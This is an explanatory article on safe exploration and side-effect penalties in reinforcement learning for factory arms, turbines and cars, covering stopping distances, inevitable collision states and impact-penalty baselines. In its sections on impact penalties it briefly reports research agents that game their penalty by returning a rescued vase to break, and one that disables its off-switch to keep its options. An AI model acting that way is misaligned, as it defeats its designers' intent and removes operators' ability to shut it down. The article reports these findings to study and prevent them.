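# Safe exploration for factory robots and vehicles that cannot simply stop

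## What do reinforcement learning, safe exploration and side effects mean for a machine in motion?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a machine's behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Errors that would only lose points in a video game can injure people in a factory or on a road, and researchers have described two separate problems. Safe exploration means keeping a machine from doing harm while it is still learning. Avoiding side effects means keeping it from damaging its surroundings as it does its job, even if it has learned that job well. Many proposed safeguards work only if the machine can do nothing at any moment without hurting anyone. A car at motorway speed, a two-legged robot in mid-stride and a chemical plant in production do not have that option.

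### A robot arm tries a shortcut

An arm on a production line lifts motor housings from a tray and seats them in a fixture. Most industrial arms would do this by replaying positions an engineer taught them, as Kim, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026). The arm in this example learns its movements instead.

The program that chooses the movements is called the agent, or learner. Many times a second, it reads the state, which consists of the joints' angles and speeds and the camera and force sensor readings. It then picks an action, a voltage for each motor, and the arm moves. A moment later the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. The designer decides how to compute the reward, for example by giving the agent 10 points for each housing in the fixture and subtracting 1 point for each second that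 passes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the reward as a function R(x, u) of the state x and the action u, and describes a cycle common to most reinforcement learning algorithms, in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, and observes the next state and the reward.

The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. Learning consists of changing the policy so that more reward comes in over time. Researchers usually measure "over time" by the return, the sum of all rewards from the present moment t onwards:

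$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and a good agent chooses actions by value more than by the next reward alone. Swinging wide around the tray loses half a point now, but it is still the right move if it prevents a jammed housing later.

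An episode is one attempt, from tray to fixture. A reset then puts everything back in a starting position for the next one. In a simulator, a single command does this and undoes all damage. On the factory floor, somebody has to fetch a new housing if the old one breaks, and a reset cannot undo an injury such as a broken finger.

The arm's current policy carries each housing over the top of the fixture in four seconds. A lower path, along the front edge of the bench, would take three, but the agent has never tried it and can only find this out by trying. Exploration means taking actions whose results the agent does not yet know, in order to learn from them. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.01 and twenty decisions a second, the arm makes a random choice every five seconds on average. Amodei,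 Olah and colleagues observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that common methods of this kind do nothing to avoid danger. They added that a strategy which explores coherently over longer periods could do more harm than isolated random actions. Trying the whole path along the bench is this longer kind of exploration. On one of these trials, a worker reaches in to free a loose cable, and the arm strikes the worker's hand.

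Workers do come near robots on production lines. Kim and colleagues ran two arms without a fence on a live motor line in Pohang, South Korea, where an operator came to load or remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes. The arms slowed down or paused when someone approached, and they tried no new paths because their controllers had learned beforehand, largely by imitating human demonstrations. Kim and colleagues count "risky exploratory motions" among the burdens that learning methods place on engineers in the field.

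### Two explanations for the same injury

The arm may have hit the hand because the agent had not learned that hands appear along the front of the bench, even though the designer had put a heavy penalty on touching a person. In that case, more experience would have taught it to keep to the high path. Alternatively, the reward may have included only the points for housings and seconds. Then even an agent with a complete model of the line, including the hands, would still choose the low path whenever a collision delayed it by less than the second that path saved.

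Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, separate these explanations with a thought experiment. They imagine an oracle that delivers the best possible policy for the given reward, without any learning. They reserve the term "side effects" for harm that would occur even then, and leave harm that comes from the learning algorithm to the literature on safe exploration. Their test sorts accidents by cause, so it can classify two identical injuries differently.

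Side effects are hard to prevent because the designer has to specify everything the machine should leave as it is. Lindner and colleagues split the reward into a part for the task and a part for these requirements on the environment. The task part is fairly easy to specify, since the task is the reason for building the machine. Amodei and colleagues make the same point with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the room also holds electrical sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage.

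Penalizing the harm in the reward may not be enough either. If the arm loses 1,000 points for striking a hand, and the low path saves one second per housing, worth one point, the best policy takes the low path whenever the chance of a strike is below one in a thousand. At one housing a minute, a chance just under that limit means a struck hand about every two eight-hour shifts. By the oracle test these injuries are side effects, even though the designer had thought of them, because they don't result from a flaw in the learning.

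Lindner and colleagues illustrate side effects with an agent that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the production rate. Several reactions can make the product, and each produces different waste. Even if the designer subtracts points for the mass of waste, the highest-scoring reaction may be one that releases a small amount of something toxic rather than one that releases a larger amount of harmless gas. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* gives a road example, in which a delivery robot is told to be as quick as possible. The optimal course under that reward may include running over a cat.

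In a factory, a robot arm that is still learning may collide with itself or nearby objects, or put more torque on its joints than they can bear, because it cannot yet predict what its actions do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses this example. On the road, an automated car learning in live traffic may drive into other vehicles or people. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) opens with this case. Both kinds of accident can happen even when the reward is entirely correct.

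In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included side effects and safe exploration in a list of five problems. It attributed side effects to wrong objectives and classed safe exploration as a problem of harm during learning. Its fictional office-cleaning robot causes a side effect when it knocks over a vase to clean faster, and explores unsafely when it pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop.

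A year later Leike and colleagues made the distinction measurable. They built grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers really want. In the side-effects world, the reward and the hidden score differ. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step, but the shorter route pushes a box against a wall or into a corner, where the agent can no longer push it back. This lowers only the hidden score, by 5 or 10 points. In the safe-exploration world, the reward and the hidden score are identical. A robot that is not waterproof must cross an island without touching the water, both during and after learning, and it receives its distance from the water as a warning signal. The two standard learning algorithms they tested became good at collecting the visible reward, but scored badly on the hidden score where the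 two differed. They note that this was to be expected, since neither algorithm had any means of handling the mismatch.

Remedies for one problem therefore do little for the other. Training the arm entirely in a simulator keeps the worker safe during the trials, but if the reward doesn't account for hands, the arm will still take the low path once it is in use. Even a flawless reward doesn't protect the worker during the first thousand attempts, while the arm is still learning.

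Some accidents do not fit neatly under either heading. A robot arm trained thoroughly around bare hands may fail to recognise a gloved one. The oracle would not make that mistake, so the fault lies in the learning, but the arm was not exploring when it happened. Amodei and colleagues treat this separately, as a failure to cope with conditions that differ from training.

### The action that stands for doing nothing

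Researchers who study side effects commonly assume that the agent has a no-op (short for "no operation"), an action that stands for doing nothing. A policy that always takes the no-op represents a machine that never intervenes.

Safety proposals use the no-op, or doing nothing, in several ways. Designers can compare the effects of an agent's actions with what would have happened had it done nothing, and subtract an impact penalty for the difference from its reward. Doing nothing is also the obvious choice for a machine waiting for a human to approve a doubtful action, and it is often what an off-switch makes a machine do. In one of the worlds that Leike and colleagues built, a warehouse robot enters a narrow corridor where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it in place for the rest of the episode. The interruption is meant to prevent collisions with workers, so holding still is treated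 as safe.

Leike and colleagues write that an agent that does nothing is safe in their grid worlds. The assumption also holds for an idle cleaning robot, which leaves the floor dirty but harms nobody. Amodei and colleagues recognized early on that it doesn't hold everywhere, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing will probably end in a crash.

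In Yang and colleagues' formulation, an interaction cannot end until the task is finished, so a learner cannot avoid a violation by halting one step before the unsafe state. It has to be on a course that stays safe indefinitely. This requirement is stricter than those in most game-like test worlds, and more realistic for heavy or fast machines.

### Four kinds of machine

The terms used for the production line also apply to legged robots, continuous industrial processes and road vehicles. The largest differences are in what counts as an episode and what a reset would require.

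| Machine | State | Actions | Episode | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Joint angles and speeds, camera images | Motor voltages or target positions | One part handled | Return to the start position, supply a new part |
| Legged robot | Joint angles, tilt of the body, contact of the feet | Joint torques or target positions | One walk, up to a fall or a time limit | Someone sets it back on its feet |
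| Continuous process | Temperatures, pressures, flows | Settings of heaters, valves and stirrers | No natural one, since production runs on | Shut down, clean out, start again |
| Vehicle | Position, speed, surrounding traffic | Steering, accelerator, brake | One trip | None in the middle of traffic |

### Learning before use and learning in use

How much exploration people are exposed to depends on when the agent learns. Yang and colleagues distinguish two modes. In the first, the agent trains offline before it starts work, using a simulator or a large store of recorded data, so its mistakes during training hurt nobody. In the second, it learns on the real machine while working. They say robots and automated cars often need the second mode because accurate simulators and task-specific data are scarce.

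A policy that stays fixed once work begins is easier to assess, because engineers can test the same policy that people will encounter. The scheduler in *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) learned offline to assign jobs to robots, then ran as a fixed policy in a factory that makes door headers for elevators. The older rule-based logic had left one of the two production lines idle about a third of the time. The learned policy kept the lines busy 98.2% and 100% of the time, though the trial covered an order of only five workpieces. A fixed policy does not explore while it works, but it can still have side effects and encounter conditions that its training did not include.

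Other systems change between rounds of use. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how engineers at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, taught a robot to pick a transparent accessory bag out of a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package. They repeatedly collected data on site, retrained the policy, evaluated it, and gathered more examples of how to recover from its failures. They accumulated 2,535 episodes, about ten hours in all. The policy stayed fixed while the robot ran it and changed only when the engineers retrained it.

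Continuing to learn during deployment shortens that loop. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots to one shared policy and gave them eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The policy started from earlier data. The robots then worked mostly on their own, with a human sometimes stepping in, while a central learner updated the policy from their pooled successes and failures and periodically sent them the new version. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of this practice. The reward was 1 for an episode that ended in success and 0 otherwise. That suits a learner that must handle many tasks, but it includes no separate term for damage done on the way to a success, so any protection for the surroundings has to come from the definition of success or from outside the reward.

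Nearly everyone who wrote that paper works at AgiBot, a robot maker that has also piloted reinforcement learning on an active production line with the manufacturer Longcheer Technology. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays the company's announcement, which describes the pilot as AgiBot's first use of the technique on a running line.

If a machine learns while in use, testing only the finished policy for safety comes too late. Yang and colleagues distinguish safe exploration from the wider field of safe reinforcement learning by its requirement that every intermediate policy be safe, including the poor ones the agent passes through before reaching a good one. The requirement still applies when the agent starts from a well-trained policy because, in their account, even an agent that only fine-tunes its behaviour on the job will face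 uncertainty outside the region it knows to be safe.

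## Why is doing nothing unsafe for a moving vehicle or a running machine?

In a grid world, an agent that selects a no-op stays in its cell. On a physical machine, an engineer has to decide what the motors do when the agent selects it. "Nothing" can mean at least four things: the motors lose power, the controller repeats its last command, it holds the machine's present position, or it brakes. These options have different results, as the examples of a car in a bend and an arm carrying a motor housing show.

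| Meaning of "nothing" | Car in a bend at 30 m/s | Arm carrying a housing |
|---|---|---|
| No motor power | Rolls on, losing speed slowly | Sinks under its own weight unless brakes lock the joints |
| Repeat the last command | Keeps turning after the bend has ended | Keeps driving the joints the same way, whatever is in front of them |
| Hold position | Impossible until the car has stopped | Stays put with the motors working, and may keep pressing on a trapped hand |
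| Brake | Stops after some distance, with traffic behind it | Stops after some distance, and the housing may slip |

Many legged robots fall over when they lose power, so for them the first meaning is the worst.

Control engineers have faced this choice in systems that send commands over an unreliable network, where they must decide what a motor does when no command arrives. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two simplest rules, setting the command to zero and repeating the previous one, and found that neither was better in general, even for very simple systems. For example, if a car loses a command during a long braking manoeuvre, it should repeat the previous one, because a zero command would release the brakes. But if it loses the command that straightens the wheels after a lane change, repeating the previous one would steer it off the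 road.

A machine that never leaves its foundations has the same difficulty. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simplified simulation of a gas turbine in which the agent can decrease, keep or increase the fuel. "Keep" looks like a natural no-op. More fuel yields more power, but it also feeds a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. With the fuel level f between 0 and 1, the humming h changes at each step according to

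$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

The humming grows when the fuel level is above half and dies down to a low level when it is below half. At a fuel level of 0.6 and a humming of 1, the agent is still earning a good reward. If it then chooses only "keep", the humming rises by 20% a step and passes the damage threshold on the twelfth step.

### How much room a stop takes

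Braking is often the best of the four meanings, but it needs distance. A machine that moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then slows down at a constant rate a covers

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle moving at speed v continues at that speed while its sensors, computer and brakes respond. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a for a time v/a. Its average speed during braking is v/2, so it travels a further v²/(2a) before it stops.

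A car moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay travels 15 m before it begins to slow and another 64 m before it stops, for a total of about 79 m in nearly five seconds. The tip of a robot arm moving at 2 m/s, with a 0.1-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², travels 0.2 m before it begins to slow and another 0.4 m before it stops, or 0.6 m in all. A worker loading parts may well be standing closer than that.

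Since the second term grows with the square of the speed, slowing down early greatly shortens the stopping distance. At 15 m/s the same car stops in about 24 m, less than a third of the distance.

The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If an object approaches at speed v_b, the machine has to stop and then back away at v_b or faster. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) gives the braking part of the required gap as (v + v_b)²/(2a). For the arm and a hand moving towards it at 1 m/s, this is 0.9 m. The two close another 0.3 m during the delay, so the arm needs 1.2 m, twice as much as for a stationary obstacle.

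Having enough room to stop doesn't help if the agent doesn't react to an obstacle. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested six learned driving models on camera images from real drives at 5 to 40 km/h. They edited in pedestrians and stationary cars at points the vehicle would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. Some of the collisions were unavoidable, because with half a second left, even instant braking at 8 m/s² prevents a collision only below about 29 km/h, but excluding such cases barely changed the results. Four of the six models hardly altered their planned path for a pedestrian. In the best result for any model, with two seconds' warning of a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were still unsafe. One of the models learned to brake hard after brief further training on edited scenes, which suggests that the weakness comes from the models' training data.

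### Places where a machine can rest

A safe resting state is a condition in which the machine can remain indefinitely without harm. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a mathematical version, the safe equilibrium point. It is a pair of a state x and an action u for which

$$x = f(x, u)$$

where f gives the next state and x lies within the safety limits. Taking the action u leaves the machine exactly as it was.

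This definition doesn't require u to be zero. Bastani's examples are a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water, and the quadcopter stays up only because its motors run. Some equilibria are also unstable, so a tiny push grows into a fall unless a controller keeps correcting it. Engineers therefore look for a region around the equilibrium where a controller can keep the machine indefinitely, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does. The simulated turbine can be in equilibrium while running at any steady fuel level below one half.

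A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, let it circle instead. If one lap is free of obstacles, so is every later lap, so checking one circle covers all of them. Their small aircraft had to stay between 50 and 120 m from the Alpine terrain and needed a turning radius of about 67 m. Circles within these limits existed only over the flatter ground, so the aircraft could not circle safely in the steepest parts of the map.

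A state is recoverable if some available series of actions leads from it to a safe resting state without harm on the way. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), a driving robot's state is recoverable if the robot can safely brake to a stop.

Searching through every possible series of actions takes too long on a moving machine, so engineers usually test something narrower. Bastani counts a state as recoverable only if one backup policy, a known and cautious way of acting, brings the machine to rest within a set number of steps. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the recoverable set in the same way, for a given policy and a given time. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, its backup policy can only brake, and a tree falls 60 m ahead. The state fails the test even if the next lane is empty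 and a swerve would have worked. The narrower test is cautious, so it rules out some states that are in fact safe.

The definition is more complicated when other people are involved. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) considers a robot that shares its surroundings with a human driver, and defines a state as recoverable if some sequence of actions by both brings everything safely to a stop. Under this definition, the robot's safety depends partly on the human braking too.

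### When a crash is certain but has not happened

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, named the situation that a machine must never enter. In an inevitable collision state, no collision has occurred yet, but every course the machine could still take eventually ends in one. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a large wall. Braking at 7 m/s², it would need about 55 m to stop, even if it braked without delay.

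A check that looks only at the present state would have passed the vehicle at 50 m, 20 m and 2 m from the wall, because the vehicle was not touching it. But by 50 m, braking could no longer prevent the crash. To be useful, the check has to reject the action that leads into such a state, while the vehicle can still do something else.

According to Fraichard, a check that guarantees safety must account for how fast the machine can slow down and turn, how other objects will move, and the whole future. Looking ahead as far as the stopping time is enough if the other objects are fixed. But if they move, a collision can become certain now and happen at any later time, so no fixed limit on how far ahead the check looks can guarantee safety.

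By this standard, the museum guide robots of the time fell short, because the methods that steered Rhino in Bonn and Minerva in Washington treated a walking person as a stationary object. Yet these robots had worked in crowds for long periods without noticeable trouble. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because visitors had stepped out of the way, but he offered no experiment to test this. Still, an accident-free record among attentive people is weak evidence that a machine can avoid collisions by itself.

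Hans and colleagues call the turbine's equivalent of an inevitable collision state supercritical. By their equations, if the agent starts with no fuel and no humming and raises the fuel by 0.05 at every step, it reaches a fuel level of 0.85 with a humming of about 0.98, and can still recover by lowering the fuel. One more increase takes the humming to 1.76. Even if the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, the turbine will cross the damage threshold on the fourth. The reward at 1.76 is about 3.1, more than twice the average that the best possible policy achieves, so an agent that judged its safety by the current reward would have no warning.

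LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state makes collision inevitable, and that the problem worsens with momentum and clutter. A machine can also enter such a state through no mistake of its own. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes another road user swerving abruptly into a vehicle's path and leaving it no way to avoid a collision. In that work, looking further ahead could make collisions less likely, but it also made the cautious safety controller take over much more often.

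In a later article on self-driving cars, Fraichard explains that a car that allows for every position other road users might reach can run out of safe plans. The further ahead it looks, the larger the area these positions cover, until it fills the whole road. Working with probabilities avoids this problem, but then the car can only reduce the risk. Fraichard proposes a weaker but achievable guarantee that the vehicle will be standing still if a collision happens. If everything that moved met this guarantee, there would be no collisions. Until then, a car that meets it may still block traffic or be in the way of a driver who has not noticed it.

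### Actions cut off halfway

Stopping can also do harm when there is plenty of room to stop, because it interrupts the machine's task. An arm that halts with a housing half seated in the fixture may leave it jammed, or drop it if the gripper loses power. A mixing vessel that stops heating halfway through a reaction may hold a product that nobody can store or safely drain.

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, describes physical actions as "not atomic". In computing, an atomic operation either finishes completely or leaves no trace. A bank transfer can work like this, but an interrupted weld stays half-finished. Gill-Lakhowal therefore wants automation teams to define approved exit states for robots that lose their authorization to continue. This can happen without a fault or hazard, since a movement can be physically safe but no longer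 permitted. For the arm with the half-seated housing, the approved exit might be to finish the insertion or put the part back in the tray.

The article recommends testing this by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's actions with the approved plan. It also recommends that teams record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. For a moving arm, that time is part of the delay t in the stopping formula.

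Some factories already have part of what they need to interrupt a machine safely. PackML, a set of guidelines for packaging machines, allows up to 17 machine states, listed in Schneider Electric's *Operation Modes*. "Held", "suspended", "stopped" and "aborted" are separate states, each with a matching transitional state such as "stopping". According to the OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, a machine counts as suspended only after it completes all the steps required to suspend it, and even then it may keep cycling without making any product. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to verify how much such standards cover. This matters more for a machine that is still learning, because an interruption may come in the middle of a movement that nobody has programmed a way to end.

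A machine that cannot safely do nothing needs a resting state, a way to reach it, and room to do so. Lim and colleagues planned for all three before their aircraft set off along a route. Their planner accepted only destinations where the aircraft could circle clear of obstacles, then looked for a clear path to one. The aircraft could reach the circle from any point on such a path by following the rest of it, so no point was an inevitable collision state. A car at 30 m/s needs 79 m of clear road to stop. The turbine needs enough margin below its damage threshold for the humming to keep growing while the fuel is reduced.

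## How can side effects be measured when inaction is not a safe baseline?

Impact penalties are an attempt to prevent side effects that nobody thought to list. Lindner and colleagues fit most published versions into one formula:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, such as the points for motor housings in the fixture. The baseline state b_t is the state the surroundings would have reached by time t in the imagined course of events. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state s_t and the baseline state into a number. The agent loses λ points for each unit of deviation, where λ is zero or more. At λ = 0 the agent ignores its impact, and at a very large λ its best policy is to stay as close to the baseline as possible.

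With a side-effect penalty, the designer does not have to list every vase, socket and hand the robot must not harm, but must choose a baseline against which to measure side effects. Most recent proposals build this baseline from the no-op, the action of doing nothing.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. In another, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal.

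The simplest baseline is the starting state, the surroundings as they were when the agent began. It works for the vase, which was whole at the start. But in the sushi world it led agents to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state. A car with this baseline would have a reason to interfere with other people's journeys.

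The inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had chosen the no-op from the start of the episode. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent loses no points when that happens. But the vase would have broken, so once the agent rescues it, the unbroken vase is a deviation from the baseline and the agent loses points at every step. Suppose the loss is 1 point a step and the agent lifts the vase off the belt at step 3 of a 20-step episode. The agent loses about 17 points if it leaves the vase in safety, but only a few if it puts the vase straight back on the belt to break, and it keeps the 50 it has already earned. Researchers call this offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues' agents did it under several of the penalties tested.

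*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive. At each step, the baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had chosen the no-op instead of its latest action. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent stops losing points and gains nothing by putting it back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent kept the vase safe under every penalty that used this baseline.

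Comparing the branches only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, researchers simulate both branches further into the future, with the agent choosing only no-ops in each, and compare the results. They call these simulations inaction rollouts.

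Some offsetting is desirable, though. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind through the open door may knock over a vase, so the agent ought to close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent loses points for the vase when it opens the door and gets none back for closing it. Similarly, a car that accelerates towards a pedestrian crossing loses points for the predicted collision when it speeds up. From then on, the baseline of doing nothing includes the collision, so braking counts as a deviation and earns no points back.

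### Lost options and changed options

The deviation measure is a separate choice. Krakovna and colleagues began with the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. One broken vase already makes that impossible, so the penalty reaches its maximum whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at all the states the agent could still get to:

$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

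S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and ρ(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, it shrinks with each step needed to reach s. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Because of the maximum with zero, lost options add to the penalty, but new ones don't reduce it.

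Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the penalty depends on how much the agent's actions change the score it could achieve on each. Krakovna and colleagues write it as

$$d_{AU}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| V_i(b_t) - V_i(s_t) \big|$$

where V_i(x) is the best return the agent could obtain from state x if it were pursuing goal i, and N is the number of goals. Random goals are useful because different goals often depend on the same things. Turner and colleagues give the example of expensive factory equipment that can make many kinds of widget. Damage to it interferes with many goals at once, probably including one that the designer forgot to specify. Five random goals were enough in their tests.

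This measure is two-sided, meaning that it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains is useful when, for example, an agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. By disabling the off-switch, the agent keeps abilities that it would have lost in the baseline, and a one-sided measure would not penalize this. In one of five grid worlds tested by Turner and colleagues, an agent using a version of their method that counted only losses disabled the switch. The full version, with the two-sided measure, the stepwise baseline and rollouts, achieved the best outcome in all five.

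### A stopped truck 60 m ahead

All these grid worlds have a no-op that does no damage by itself. But if a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m behind a stopped truck, and the no-op means "hold speed and steering", the no-op makes the car hit the truck in three seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay would stop the car in about 39 m, 21 m short of the truck. Braking at 3 m/s² after the same delay would end in a collision at 10 m/s.

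Suppose the deviation measure scores what the car can still do afterwards from 0 (a wreck) to 100 (an undamaged car), and a car that has hit a truck at 10 m/s scores 40. The baseline is the wreck, so it scores 0.

| Manoeuvre | Outcome | Score | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Collision at 20 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | Collision at 10 m/s | 40 | 40 | 0 |
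| Brake firmly | Stops 21 m short | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The two-sided measure gives the safest manoeuvre the largest penalty. If λ is 1, completing the delivery earns fewer than 100 points, and the designer's reward has no term for collisions, the highest-scoring policy is to drive into the truck. The one-sided measure doesn't penalise the stop, but it doesn't penalise the collision at 10 m/s either, because the baseline was worse.

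The stepwise baseline spreads the penalty over many steps but doesn't remove it. A tenth of a second of firm braking slows the car from 20 to 19.3 m/s. If the agent then does nothing, the car still hits the truck, but slightly less hard. The agent loses a few points for this improvement and a few more at each further step. As long as every reduction in speed raises the score, the losses add up to the same 100 points by the time the car has stopped, ignoring discounting.

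Avoiding a crash and avoiding a shutdown both leave the agent able to do more than it could in the baseline, so a measure of ability alone cannot distinguish them, whether it is one-sided or two-sided. To separate them, the designer needs a different baseline or information about which changes are good.

Krakovna and colleagues recognised the masking effect. In their example, a car is on a winding road where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Comparing with the beginning of the episode instead of the previous step doesn't necessarily help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

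Philosophers and computer scientists have met the same difficulty in defining harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine an automated car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, while its human driver, Bob, would need ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less severely than the collision would have. Bob says the car harmed him. They define an event as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being, and people may reasonably disagree about the default. Bob's injury is worse than a default of arriving unhurt but better than a default of the more severe crash.

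### Surroundings in which every action looks large

Even with a good baseline, the penalty may be too sensitive. When a car changes lanes, the driver behind slows down a little, and a few cars miss the next green light. An hour later, many vehicles are in different places than they would otherwise have been. If the deviation measure includes their positions, an ordinary lane change counts as an enormous impact.

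Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent in surroundings like this does nothing unless the designer lowers λ enough to let it act, and then it may cause harm that the penalty does not distinguish from trivial changes. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more consequences of each movement. They consider the sensitivity tolerable when it affects only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, but crippling when it affects ordinary ones, such as moving.

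Coarser descriptions help to some extent. A designer might ignore individual cars and measure only the average delay and the number of injuries. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, would also count only effects that the agent can predict, since even lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather. But choosing what to measure depends on human values, and impact penalties were supposed to reduce the need to specify those. Lindner and colleagues also describe comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, so that random disturbances would largely average out. In 2021, they knew of no concrete method that did this.

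Adjusting λ does not reliably solve the problem either. Designers commonly start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that one reduction may take the agent directly from inaction to harm. The useful range can be narrow. In Turner and colleagues' worlds where the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, no agent with λ above 1 finished the task, because finishing ended the episode and prevented the agent from pursuing any other goal. If designers choose a high λ out of caution for the car behind the truck, the car holds its speed and steering.

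### Braking as the baseline

One fix is to replace the no-op baseline with a policy that experts know to be safe. If the baseline is firm braking in lane, both measures give the truck sensibly ordered penalties of 0 for stopping, 60 for the collision at 10 m/s and 100 for the collision at full speed. A backup policy would be a natural choice of baseline.

Lindner and colleagues mention designing a safe policy to use as the baseline, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a baseline for a car, but add that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

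With a braking baseline, the agent may also lose points for making progress on a clear road, because the imagined car stops while the real one drives on. One way to avoid this is to compare only the harm in the two scenarios.

### Harm compared with a default policy

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, developed such a comparison with medical decisions in mind. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, of whom half recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected loss relative to a default action, counting only the cases in which the person ends up worse off. The default need not be inaction,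 and for a careless doctor they suggest using standard clinical practice.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, applied the idea to vehicles, with braking as part of the default policy. They needed it for a practical reason. A common training method keeps increasing the penalty for constraint violations until they stop. If some episodes begin with a crash that nobody can avoid, the penalty rises without end and disrupts the learning. Their limit makes the agent answerable only for violations that it causes or makes worse. In simplified notation, the harm at a state is

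$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ G_{\text{learner}} - \max(0,\ G_{\text{default}})\big)\Big]$$

where G_learner is the worst constraint violation along the learner's course, and G_default is the worst one expected if the default policy had taken over from the same state. Positive values are violations, and negative values are safety margins. The learner has to keep H at zero.

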